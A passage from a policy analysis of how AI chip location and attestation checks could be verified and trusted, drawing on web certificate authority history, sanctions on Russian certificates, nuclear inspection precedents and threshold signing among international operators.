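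In the Apple case, the company could fight the order in court and had a commercial reason to, whereas BIS would not sue to block its own government's instructions. This should make an American company somewhat more trustworthy than an American agency. But a foreign state cannot observe this difference, because it would not be a party to the case and, under a secrecy order, might never learn that there was one.

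American officials have used the same reasoning about China. They urged allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks partly because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei, like NVIDIA, denied having backdoors. The American and Chinese legal systems are not equivalent, since American companies can challenge orders before independent judges and sometimes win. Still, a government that excluded Huawei because of what Chinese law could force the company to do will find it hard to accept NVIDIA's assurances alone.

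A country can reduce its exposure by running the verifier itself. If the verifier worked from stored copies of NVIDIA's data, as Trust Outpost allows, NVIDIA would have few records to hand over. The problems in the last two rows of the table would remain, because NVIDIA would still sign the firmware and maintain the revocation list.

### Buyers who accept American conditions

Few other governments could copy China's refusal, because few have a chip industry of their own. Gulf and South-East Asian buyers have mostly accepted American conditions in return for chips.

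In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The announced terms of these deals did not include a verifier of its own for either Gulf state. The Gulf states may care less than China about American access to their records, but they also had less bargaining power.

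Malaysia does some of the checking itself. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips or moves them through the country. Its officials act under Malaysian law and can enter a warehouse where a BIS officer would need permission. But the permit covers chips that leave the country, so it would not reveal a Chinese customer renting them remotely.

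Cloud companies in Southeast Asia have had less say. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that they must join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The 51% rule seems to worry them more. In *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Udinmwen (2026) highlights the reaction "It will definitely hurt business."

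The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a provider earns $100 million a year, $60 million of it from Chinese customers. If it found no new customers, its other $40 million would have to make up at least 51% of revenue, so its total could be no more than

$40 million / 0.51 ≈ $78.4 million.

It would lose about $21.6 million, more than a fifth of its revenue, while installing a free monitoring agent costs almost nothing. Since the agent cannot identify a chip's renters, NVIDIA would have to enforce the 51% rule using the provider's accounts.

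Unlike China, European governments are US allies, and their main complaint is dependence on the US. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the US, partly because section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. A new agreement replaced it in 2023, but the worry remains. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

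France has a certification that addresses this worry. SecNumCloud requires cloud providers to be protected from non-European law, partly through limits on foreign ownership. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the certification for a service built on Google's technology.

European calls for digital sovereignty have focused much more on cloud services than on chip attestation, but the S3NS arrangement could be adapted for chips. A European company could run NVIDIA's verifier software on European servers, keep the raw reports and answer only to European courts. It would still need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, just as S3NS still needs Google's software. This would do much to protect a European government from American snooping, but after a sudden cut-off the service could keep working only as long as its stored data lasted.

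### When an adversary's distrust matters

China's objections largely don't matter for chips that no Chinese buyer may lawfully own, because export controls are meant to work without China's agreement. For example, a location check on a Blackwell chip in Malaysia needs cooperation there, not in Beijing.

Prices in mainland China support this view. In late October sellers were offering servers with smuggled Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each. If buyers will pay that much for American hardware despite official warnings about backdoors, neither winning nor losing Beijing's trust would reduce smuggling much.

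China's objections matter when Washington wants to sell chips. The H20 and H200 were lawful exports, and Beijing could decline them. If BIS made location checks a condition of H200 licences and Beijing refused the chips, the US would lose both the sale and the location data. Someone who thinks China should have no advanced American chips would welcome the refusal, while an administration that hopes to keep Chinese companies dependent on NVIDIA would not.

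China's complaints can also influence other buyers. Transformer describes the argument that compulsory tracking could drive foreign governments away from American technology and make Huawei the more viable option, though it adds that Chinese chips are far behind. That gap makes a widespread switch unlikely for now. But Beijing already considers domestic chips good enough for much inference, and sceptical governments elsewhere could switch most easily for that work.

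Enacting the Chip Security Act would strengthen Beijing's case by giving the CAC an American statute to cite. In 2025 the agency could cite only proposals and unnamed experts. Geopolitechs predicted that year that a formal review of NVIDIA would remain a strong possibility if the US kept pushing for location checks and the company failed to convince the CAC.

China's trust in the verifier would matter most if Washington wanted checks on chips inside Chinese data centres, as part of an agreement that limited both countries' AI development. Washington could not use American export law to impose such checks on Chinese-made chips, so it would need Beijing's consent. Beijing would have a good reason to refuse if the verifier had to obey secret American orders.

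## Web certificate authorities as third-party verifiers

Website owners have relied on outside bodies to vouch for them since the 1990s, and some have lost that backing because of sanctions. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank and not an impostor. That evidence is a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given web address. The certificate resembles the one a chipmaker issues for a device, but a certificate authority usually has no stake in the website it vouches for.

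Each browser comes with a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. If a site's certificate comes from an authority not on the list, visitors can see a warning or an error page, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains for Google's Chrome. An authority can revoke a single certificate, and a browser maker can drop an authority from its list. Authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum.

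Browser makers can drop a certificate authority, but NVIDIA certifies the keys of its own AI chips, and nobody can replace it with another certifier.

### DigiNotar's last summer

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began as a collaboration between notaries. The security company Fox-IT investigated a break-in there, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates its start to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and considered its list incomplete. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google in an attack that affected 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

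DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked 332 certificates by 27 July and thought it had contained the damage, but it missed the Google certificate, which was not in its records. Its OCSP service made this worse. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), explains that the service normally answered "good" for serial numbers it had no record of. From 1 September it answered "revoked" instead. A chip verifier should reject unknown serial numbers from the start, as NVIDIA's default policy does.

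Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar completely within days of learning about the Google certificate. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could establish how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under a Dutch government programme, because the government had assessed them as safe. After auditing DigiNotar, the government withdrew its assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

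The removal nearly shut down most Dutch government websites, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011). The government persuaded Microsoft to delay a Windows security update by a week to give officials time to check their systems. On 3 September a director acting for the Dutch state took charge of DigiNotar's operations. On 20 September the parent company announced DigiNotar's bankruptcy, according to eWeek's *Dutch CA Files for Bankruptcy After Security Breach* (2011).

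The Dutch government judged DigiNotar's security while also being a customer with a strong interest in finding it secure. A government that ran or hired a chip verifier could have the same conflict of interest. DigiNotar also kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder tampered with them, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. An operator of landmark servers should therefore store its results where its own administrators cannot edit them.

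A commenter on Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, without due process for DigiNotar or its innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That reply is fair for a browser, but it would be little help to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur whose chips had failed a check that US law required.

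### How long customers had to move

Later removals were slower. Google announced in September 2017 that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign and Thawte. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had issued numerous certificates that broke industry rules and had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert rather than rebuild its systems. Chrome carried out the removal in stages, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

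Chrome dropped Entrust in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In 2025, Chrome dropped Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock for similar reasons (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025).

| Authority | Announcement | Cut-off | Time to move | Certificates issued before the cut-off |
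|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | About 30 August 2011 | The same week | Days at most | Stopped working |
| Symantec | 11 September 2017 | 17 April 2018 for the oldest, 23 October 2018 for the rest | 7 to 13 months | Stopped working |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 12 November 2024 | About 4½ months | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 2 months | Worked until they expired |

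Browsers removed DigiNotar faster than Symantec largely because attackers were already using DigiNotar's certificates to spy on people. But Symantec also had far more customers, and removing it at once would have broken a large part of the web. A chipmaker that supplies most of the world's AI chips could expect even more patience.

The notice periods have shortened since then, partly because Chrome found a gentler method. It now rejects only certificates issued after a set date and accepts older ones until they expire. Companies that use Entrust certificates on internal networks can also override the decision on their own machines. Chrome uses the method for technical breaches too. The Spanish authority Firmaprofesional (2026) reported that Chrome notified it on 10 July 2026 that some of its certificates broke a rule about how authorities organise them, and that Chrome set a cut-off of 30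 September.

A regulator that lost faith in a chipmaker's certification could copy Chrome's date cut-off. To protect existing owners, it would keep accepting chips certified before a certain day and refuse those certified later. It would need a reliable date, because a dishonest maker could backdate a certificate. Chrome solves this by using timestamps from public logs instead of the date the authority writes into the certificate.

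Removal also shows that the browser maker has the final say. The certificates affected in 2025 included some in the name of Taiwan's Executive Yuan, its cabinet. Google, a private American company, had decided that Chrome, the world's most popular browser, would show warnings for new certificates from the authority that issued them. Google had good reasons and gave them publicly, but a foreign government could dislike this arrangement even if it trusted Google's motives.

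### Sanctions reach the certificates

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western companies stopped serving Russian customers. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) found that six of the ten largest certificate authorities stopped issuing certificates for Russian domains. It also counted revocations for sites belonging to organisations under US or UK sanctions.

| Authority | Certificates issued to sanctioned sites | Revoked |
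|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 308 | 308 |
| Sectigo | 164 | 164 |
| GlobalSign | 905 | 23 |
| Let's Encrypt | About 16,000 | 196 |

The four authorities faced broadly the same sanctions but reacted very differently, so what happened to a sanctioned bank depended on which one it used. Ordinary Russian sites coped well, mostly by using Let's Encrypt, a free American authority whose share of new Russian certificates rose above 99%. Jonker and colleagues call this reliance Russia's one area of significant exposure, because Let's Encrypt must obey US law.

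Russia's Ministry of Digital Development set up a national certificate authority in March 2022, promising certificates within five working days (The Hacker News, 2022). Jonker and colleagues found only 170 of its certificates in use by mid-May, 36 of them on sanctioned domains. Other authorities issued more than 800,000 certificates for Russian domains over the same period. Adoption lagged amid widespread suspicion of the state's motives, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026).

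No major browser trusts the national authority, so users have to install its root certificate by hand or use a Russian browser. Mediazona warns that, once installed, the root can vouch for any address, including Gmail, and that the Russian state also controls equipment through which the traffic passes. Kazakhstan tried something similar in 2019, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked its certificate. *National certification authority certificates*, a help page from the Russian company Yandex for its browser, says the certificates cannot be used to decrypt traffic. This is true of a certificate that a bank requests for its own site, but Mediazona is concerned about certificates the state could issue for sites it does not own. Yandex's browser reduces that risk by trusting the authority's certificates only for domains that appear in a public list or log.

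Russia's largest banks at first avoided the national authority by moving to GlobalSign, which is based in Japan. New CA/Browser Forum rules then required authorities to follow sanctions, and GlobalSign began revoking the banks' certificates in June 2026. The banks moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority. HARICA initially refused to revoke their certificates, arguing that it checked only who controlled a domain and was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". In late July a Greek supervisory body appeared to confirm that HARICA had revoked the disputed certificates. The banks then moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese authority, and by 3 August seven of them had certificates from the Russian state.

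Foreign certificate authorities revoked 10,974 certificates of Russian companies between July and November 2026, according to CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026). The certificates belonged to about 1,300 organisations, and GlobalSign was planning another round of revocations, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026).

HARICA was right that a body that checks one technical fact has no special ability to decide who is under sanctions. Similarly, a company that times a chip's replies cannot decide whether somebody broke an export rule. But HARICA's refusal lasted only weeks. Neither GlobalSign nor HARICA is American, yet both ended up revoking certificates, which should discourage a Gulf government that hoped a Japanese or European chip verifier would stay out of American disputes.

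### Logs that anyone can search

When DigiNotar's intruder created a certificate for Google, Google had no way to know. Public certificate logs now make this much harder to hide. Before a browser such as Chrome accepts a certificate, the authority must submit it to several approved logs, which return signed timestamps. Log operators are only supposed to add entries, and the logs' mathematical structure exposes any operator who deletes or alters one. An attacker therefore has to log a fraudulent certificate for the browser to accept it, which leaves a public record that the domain's owner can find.

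Logs let outsiders see and date an authority's mistakes, though they do not prevent them. Jonker and colleagues used the logs to work out the day each authority stopped serving Russian sites, without needing a statement from any of them. Logging also adds a way for certificates to fail. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes authorities that choose logs not approved by both Apple and Chrome, which can leave a site with a certificate that some browsers refuse.

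The drawback of public logs is that they reveal which domains have certificates. The help form on Let's Encrypt's forum, which appears in the thread *Let’s Encrypt to End Support for Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP)*, tells users that hiding their domain name is pointless because it is already public in the logs. Website owners mostly want to be found, but owners of AI chips do not, and a public list of every chip, its owner and its last verdict would help spies, thieves and competitors.

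A log for chips could avoid this by publishing some records in more detail than others. Reference values contain no information about owners, so the log could include them in full. If verifiers refused unlogged firmware, anyone could then notice NVIDIA signing a version that it had not released generally.

For revocations, the log could contain a fingerprint of the chip's serial number, the date, the reason and the body that ordered it. The 48-digit identity number in Intel's sample verdict is too long to guess if its digits are random. An owner could look up its own chip, while a stranger would learn only how many chips had lost their certificates and why. If verifiers ignored unlogged revocations, the US government could not secretly have a chip's certificate revoked, though it might still be able to hide the true reason.

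Verdicts are more delicate because they are so frequent. The verifier could combine each verdict with a long random number, known only to itself and the owner, and publish the fingerprint of the two together. The entry would mean nothing to outsiders. In a dispute, the owner could reveal the verdict and the random number, and a court could confirm that they matched the entry. A verifier that had told the owner "pass" and BIS "fail" would be unable to produce a matching entry for both unless it had logged two. The storage is trivial. A million chips with one verdict a day, at 32 bytes per fingerprint, would need

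1,000,000 × 365 × 32 bytes ≈ 11.7 GB a year.

The timing and number of revocations could still hint at whose chips they cover. If 2,000 revocations appeared the day after a cloud company had a dispute with the US government, observers would guess that the chips were that company's. Publishing in weekly batches and mixing many countries' chips in one log would make such guesses harder but not impossible.

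The log would be weakest against a chipmaker that certified a key belonging to no real chip. Web logs catch false certificates because domain owners, such as Google, know which certificates they ordered. No owner would report a false certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. An auditor could compare the number of certified keys with the number of chips that left the factory, but the chipmaker could easily explain a few dozen extra keys among a million as scrapped parts.

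### Let's Encrypt stops answering

Let's Encrypt ran an OCSP service for its certificates for ten years and shut it down on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Whenever a browser asked the service whether a site's certificate had been revoked, Let's Encrypt learned which site was being visited and from which internet address. It did not keep this information, but it could have done so by accident or been forced to by a government.

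The DigiNotar case shows how much such queries reveal. Fox-IT estimated the number of victims in Iran from the logs of DigiNotar's own OCSP service, and those logs would have been just as useful to a spy.

The other reason was the burden of running the service. At its peak in 2025 it handled about 340 billion requests a month, most of them through a network that Akamai donated. Let's Encrypt now publishes complete lists of revoked certificates instead, as Intel does for its processors, so it no longer sees individual checks. The CA/Browser Forum had already made such lists compulsory and live queries optional, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

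Let's Encrypt planned the change in steps, and would stop including the service's address in new certificates before shutting the service down (*Ending OCSP Support in 2025*). Google's certificate authority also decided to end live queries, but gave users until 1 May 2026 after some asked for more time (Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

Cost is a poor reason for a chip verifier to follow web certificate authorities in ending OCSP, which answers live queries about whether a certificate has been revoked. If a million chips each caused ten queries a day, the total would be 300 million a month, less than 0.1% of Let's Encrypt's peak. Privacy is a stronger reason, and it matters more for chips than for websites. A web query links a visitor to a site that may have millions of visitors, while NVIDIA's OCSP service can see which IP address is checking which chip. A verifier that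 never receives this information cannot hand it over under a secret order.

A list of revoked chips would be small enough for a verifier to download every hour. If the maker had revoked 1% of a million chips and each entry took 40 bytes, the list would be 10,000 × 40 bytes = 400 kilobytes. The verifier would need to check the list's date, or a dishonest data centre could keep supplying an old one.

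Lists solve the problem only for revocation. They cannot replace a ping-based location check, which works by determining where a chip is. CSET proposes that a third party run the landmark servers for these checks. That party would therefore see every check, and could protect owners only by knowing as little as possible about who they are and deleting measurements on a fixed schedule.

### A certificate for life

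Web certificates expire quickly and are easy to replace. Let's Encrypt stopped putting its OCSP address in new certificates in May 2025, and about 90 days later every certificate containing it had expired. In July 2026, HARICA discovered that it had broken its own certificate policy. According to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), on 25 July HARICA would revoke all the server certificates it had issued through one academic service between 27 March and 20 July. Site owners had a few days to renew, and those with automatic renewal had little to do.

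The seven Russian banks changed certificate authority within a few days. A chip cannot switch authorities, because only its maker's certificate authenticates its key, and on NVIDIA's chips that certificate has no expiry date. An owner whose GPU loses its certificate has to buy another GPU. At an illustrative $30,000 each, replacing a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $300 million.

This also weakens the threat of removal, which keeps web authorities honest. Google could drop Entrust because customers had dozens of alternatives. If BIS stopped accepting NVIDIA's certificates, it would lose its ability to check most of the chips it cares about, and smugglers would benefit most. NVIDIA knows this, so BIS could punish it with fines or refused export licences but could not credibly threaten to remove it.

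A second certificate would help somewhat. The independent laboratory that tests H200s before they go to China could record each chip's public key during testing and sign its own certificate for it. A verifier could then recognise the chip even if NVIDIA withdrew its certificate or closed its service. The second certificate would not protect against a leaked key, and the laboratory would still have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the key had never existed outside the chip.

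The web's experience applies much better to the operators of landmark servers, because they don't certify keys. If an operator did poor work, BIS could give exporters four months' notice to switch to another, as Chrome gave Entrust's customers, and the chips would answer the new operator's servers with the same keys.

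## Joint verification between rival states

BIS could replace a landmark operator that performed poorly, because BIS would have certified it. But if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and check each other's data centres, neither would accept an operator that the other could appoint or dismiss. No regulator or court would have authority over both countries.

Each state would also distrust the other's chipmakers. China objected to NVIDIA's H20 partly because it could not rule out hidden functions. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might be looking at chips made and certified by Huawei, which Chinese law can compel to help the state. A cloud customer who distrusts the cloud company can still rely on the chipmaker. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that under a treaty, the chip's designer, the factory,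 the cloud company and the user might all be colluding to deceive the inspectors.

Export controls mostly concern where a chip is and who has it, whereas a treaty would probably limit what chips compute, for example by capping the size of the models a country may train. To check that, the inspecting state would have to learn something about the other state's code, data and models, which the other state has strong reasons to keep secret.

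### Keys, inspectors and chipmakers in three plans

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues try to solve this with a building that neither side controls alone. The inspected state runs its AI work in its own data centre, which both sides have examined. As the work proceeds, the hardware produces cryptographic fingerprints of the code, data and results. The inspecting state receives these fingerprints, which do not reveal the contents.

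Later, the inspected state sends the real files to a "neutral mutually verified data center", perhaps in a third country. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, run the inspecting state's secret tests on them, release the result and delete the files.

Both states supply keys to encrypt the files, so neither can read them alone. The inspecting state can withhold its key to stop the other from using a newly trained model until the model passes its tests. Nothing enters or leaves the building unless both agree, and each state might reserve the right to wipe the computers if it feared a raid.

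The fingerprints can come from confidential computing on existing AI chips, which relies on keys inside those chips, or from a purpose-built device that fingerprints the traffic between groups of chips. Such a device does only one thing, so it can be simple enough for both sides' engineers to examine, or to build together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices might take only several months of focused work, while a new feature inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines.

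Baker and colleagues propose six verification "layers", each meant to catch a violation without the others. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices such as network taps and power meters, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. For the layer inside the chips, they suggest revoking the chipmaker's key for approving firmware and giving that authority to the inspecting state. The two states could also produce reference values together, by emulating a permitted start-up on a machine that keeps the inspected state's code private. These steps would take away the chipmaker's powers to approve firmware and produce reference values, both of which it keeps under every commercial arrangement.

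*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with measures that need less technology. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. They also consider remote location checks, which would fail if someone stole a chip's key.

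| | Neutral data centre (Harack and others) | Six layers (Baker and others) | Inspectors and cameras (Scher and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Both states, for the encrypted files | The inspecting state could approve firmware; each chip keeps its signing key | Nobody needs one for a visit; each chip holds one for remote checks |
| Who inspects | The inspecting state, with both states guarding the neutral site | The inspecting state or a third party, with escorts from the host | International inspectors |
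| What it needs from the chipmaker | Confidential computing, or much less if network devices do the work | Secure start-up for one layer, much less for the others | Records of chips sold; for remote checks, chips that resist tampering |
| What is not ready | A neutral site that can withstand state attackers, and the network devices | The technical layers, which states could still get around | Most methods apart from visits and interviews |

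Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years. But they say that no robust solution to the neutral site's security problems is publicly known, and that much depends on whether the site is feasible. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most approaches to need years of research. Nobody has built such a site, so the one-year estimate deserves less weight than the unsolved problems.

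The taps also have practical limits. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples. The strongest taps would sit between individual AI chips, which would require the makers to redesign proprietary connections. If states relied on the chips' own security and later found an unrepairable flaw, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

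Ansari finds that, of 20 hardware mechanisms, those that treaties need most are the least mature. Once chipmakers developed these mechanisms, spreading them widely enough would take about four more years. Treaty rules on chips are enforceable only because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, and that concentration may be ending.

### What nuclear inspectors trust

Rival states have built jointly trusted equipment before. American and Soviet teams developed and tested verification devices together during the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and inspectors had to tell banned missiles from very similar permitted ones. According to Harack and colleagues, the treaty succeeded partly because of a device that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet plant were permitted. Work on such devices began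 years before the treaty was signed.

Nuclear inspection rules let inspectors identify a missile's type without learning how it worked. Inspectors might weigh the missile and measure its outside, or look at it under a shroud, and the host's representatives stayed with them throughout. Negotiators had to agree on these procedures in great detail, and the verification protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran to 500 pages.

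The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, leaves cameras in the facilities it inspects. The cameras are tamper-evident, so a host can open one but cannot hide that it did. The agency checks the cameras on site, and it inspects facilities during construction for hidden rooms or pipes. Ansari recommends that chips also be tamper-evident, because no hardware can be guaranteed to resist a state with unlimited time. An inspector who found a broken seal would respond to it.

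Much of this would work in a data centre, perhaps more easily than in a missile plant. An inspector who walks past rows of servers learns roughly how many there are and how cables connect them, which is what the inspector came to find out, and nothing about the models they run. The numbers are manageable if inspectors take random samples. Suppose a state had removed 1% of the chips in a data centre and put dummies in their place. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips would include at least one dummy is

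1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

whether the data centre holds 50,000 chips or 500,000.

The comparison with missile inspection fails when inspectors need to know what a chip is doing. A missile's size and weight reveal its type, but the same GPU can forecast the weather or train a forbidden model with no visible difference. Inspectors would need the fingerprints and taps, which are much harder to examine than a set of scales. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, so its record is weak evidence that trusted instruments are enough by themselves.

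The dispute over kill switches also has a close parallel in nuclear history. The United States shared with the Soviet Union a type of lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. When it considered helping Pakistan with similar technology, Pakistani officials feared that the Americans could use it to stop Pakistan from firing its own weapons, and no method available at the time could settle the doubt. Such a lock reassures its owner only if the owner can confirm that nobody else controls it.

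### Three signatures out of five

If no single operator is acceptable, several could run the verifier together. Harack and colleagues suggest this for the licences that let a chip keep running. Cryptography would divide the power to issue them among several parties, who would follow a voting rule. The same method would work for attestation verdicts and revocations.

Suppose five operators, each from a different country, run their own verifiers. With threshold signing, a relying party accepts a verdict only if at least three operators have signed it, and a revocation needs at least three signatures to take effect. In the simplest form, each operator adds an ordinary signature and the relying party counts them.

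A more elegant form splits one key among the five. Suppose the key is the number 7 (a real one has dozens of digits) and lies on the curve y = 7 + 2x + x², at the point where x = 0. Each operator receives the height of the curve at one other point:

| Operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so operators 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key:

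(3 × 10) − (3 × 15) + 22 = 7.

Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two operators learn nothing about the key from their shares. In threshold signing, the operators don't assemble the key. Each signs with its own share, and software combines the partial signatures, using weights, into one signature that anyone can check against a single public key. The operators can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever knows the whole key.

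The split key would suit a chip that has room for only one public key. For verdicts, rival states would probably prefer separate signatures, which show who signed. Each verdict would need signatures from three of the five operators, so if the same report received both a pass and a fail, at least one operator would have signed both, and everyone could see which.

Sharing the work also makes the service more reliable. An operator that is up 99% of the time is down for 1% of 365 days, or 3.65 days a year. The joint service stops only when at least three of the five are down at once. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is

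(10 × 0.01³ × 0.99²) + (5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99) + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three operators out of five, and the other two terms cover four or five failing together. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the service would be down for about 5.2 of them. A relying party that accepted day-old verdicts would hardly notice.

Changing the number of signatures changes who can do what.

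| Signatures required | How many can revoke a device | How many must refuse to block a verdict | Expected time down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.2 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 17.9 days |

If a verdict requires three of the five operators' signatures, two operators cannot revoke a device on their own, and they cannot block a sound verdict because the other three can still issue it. No other threshold protects against both. Two operators could revoke any device if only two signatures were required, and could block every verdict if four were required. Requiring all five gives each operator a veto, which Harack and colleagues warn against because an attack on one location could then stop the whole system.

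Any three of the five operators, acting together, have complete control of the service. They can pass a chip that has broken the rules, fail or revoke a compliant one, or halt the service by refusing to sign. A state that joins therefore has to be confident that none of the ten possible groups of three will collude against it.

### Shared clouds and blocs

The five-minute figure assumes that the operators fail independently, and they can lose that independence without noticing. If three of them rent servers from the same cloud company, and its service is down 0.1% of the time in addition to the operators' own faults, every cloud outage stops the joint service and expected downtime rises from five minutes to almost nine hours a year. If only two share a cloud, the other three can keep the joint service running during an outage as long as all of them are working, and expected downtime is about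 21 minutes a year. A rule that no cloud may host more than two operators would therefore be worth having.

It would matter even more for security. A cloud company that could copy the signing keys of three customers could issue any verdict it liked, and its government might be able to order it to do so. Operators should keep their keys on their own premises and, given the flaws in Intel's library, avoid sharing checking software.

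Signatures on a location verdict are independent only if each operator that signs has its own evidence. If only one of the five operators has a landmark server near a data centre in Malaysia, the other four can check that operator's signature but not the chips' location. A verdict that requires three signatures therefore needs at least three operators with servers close enough to measure the distance themselves.

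States are even less independent of one another than servers are. If the five operators came from the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Brazil, the first three could outvote the other two whenever the United States persuaded Britain and Japan. Bill Foster's four-of-six licensing plan would not solve this, because all six countries would be democracies and China would see them as one bloc holding all six keys.

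Under a three-of-five rule, no bloc may hold more than two seats. The obvious compromise, two seats for each rival's side and one for a neutral state, would let the neutral state decide every dispute. Harack and colleagues expect a country that merely hosts a neutral data centre to gain little power from it, but a country with the deciding vote would gain a great deal of power and face pressure from both sides.

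Seven operators would spread that pressure more widely. Each side could hold two seats and neutral states three, with five signatures required to revoke a device. One side could then revoke a device over the other's objections only if all three neutral states agreed, and it could block a revocation with the support of one. If each operator were available 99% of the time, there would be too few available to revoke a device for only about 18 minutes a year. This arrangement is better if both rivals can agree on three neutral states, which may be harder than building the software.

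### When the operators cannot agree

A three-of-five rule can fail to produce a decision because operators can abstain. If the two sides disagree and the neutral state refuses to choose, the vote yields neither a pass nor a fail, and a relying party must decide whether to fail open or fail closed, as it would in an outage. Failing closed would let a state halt its rival's chips by provoking a dispute, while failing open would reward a state that hid evidence until the operators gave up.

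A treaty could instead let the last agreed verdict stand for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while inspectors from both sides visited the site. It could treat a host's refusal to allow the visit as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works this way, treating a failure to cooperate as a sign of a more serious violation. Requiring a visit would also protect the host, because a rival that questioned every report would have to send inspectors each time, and its complaints would soon lose credibility.

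Settling some disputes might require people to read secret files. Harack and colleagues describe assessors who would examine the material at the neutral site and report only a yes or no for each question, possibly by raising a flag that observers could see from outside. In the most extreme version, the assessors would live in isolation for years, because their memories cannot be erased afterwards as a computer's can. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases, although it might be worth doing if a treaty was about to collapse.

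The voting rule cannot stop a state from leaving. A state could cut off its data centres, seize any shared equipment on its territory and keep using its chips, unless the chips needed licences signed by the other operators. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could give each other more to lose by leaving if they gradually moved some of their computing power to neutral territory, at the same pace on both sides.

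### The certificate that five operators did not sign

The largest weakness lies outside the committee. If all five operators check an NVIDIA chip by asking NVIDIA whether its certificate is valid, NVIDIA can cause a false result by itself, which no two operators could do together. It could revoke a genuine chip's certificate, and all five operators would honestly sign a fail. Huawei could also certify a key that belongs to no real chip, which would lead all five to sign a pass.

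Countersigning would remove much of this power. Inspectors from both sides would record each chip's public key, as a laboratory could do for H200s, but they would do so when a data centre installed the chip. Three operators would then sign a joint certificate for that key. Verifiers would rely on the joint certificate and treat a revocation by the chipmaker only as a warning until three operators adopted it. The operators would have to act quickly, because otherwise somebody might use a stolen key for weeks while a committee considered a genuine warning about it.

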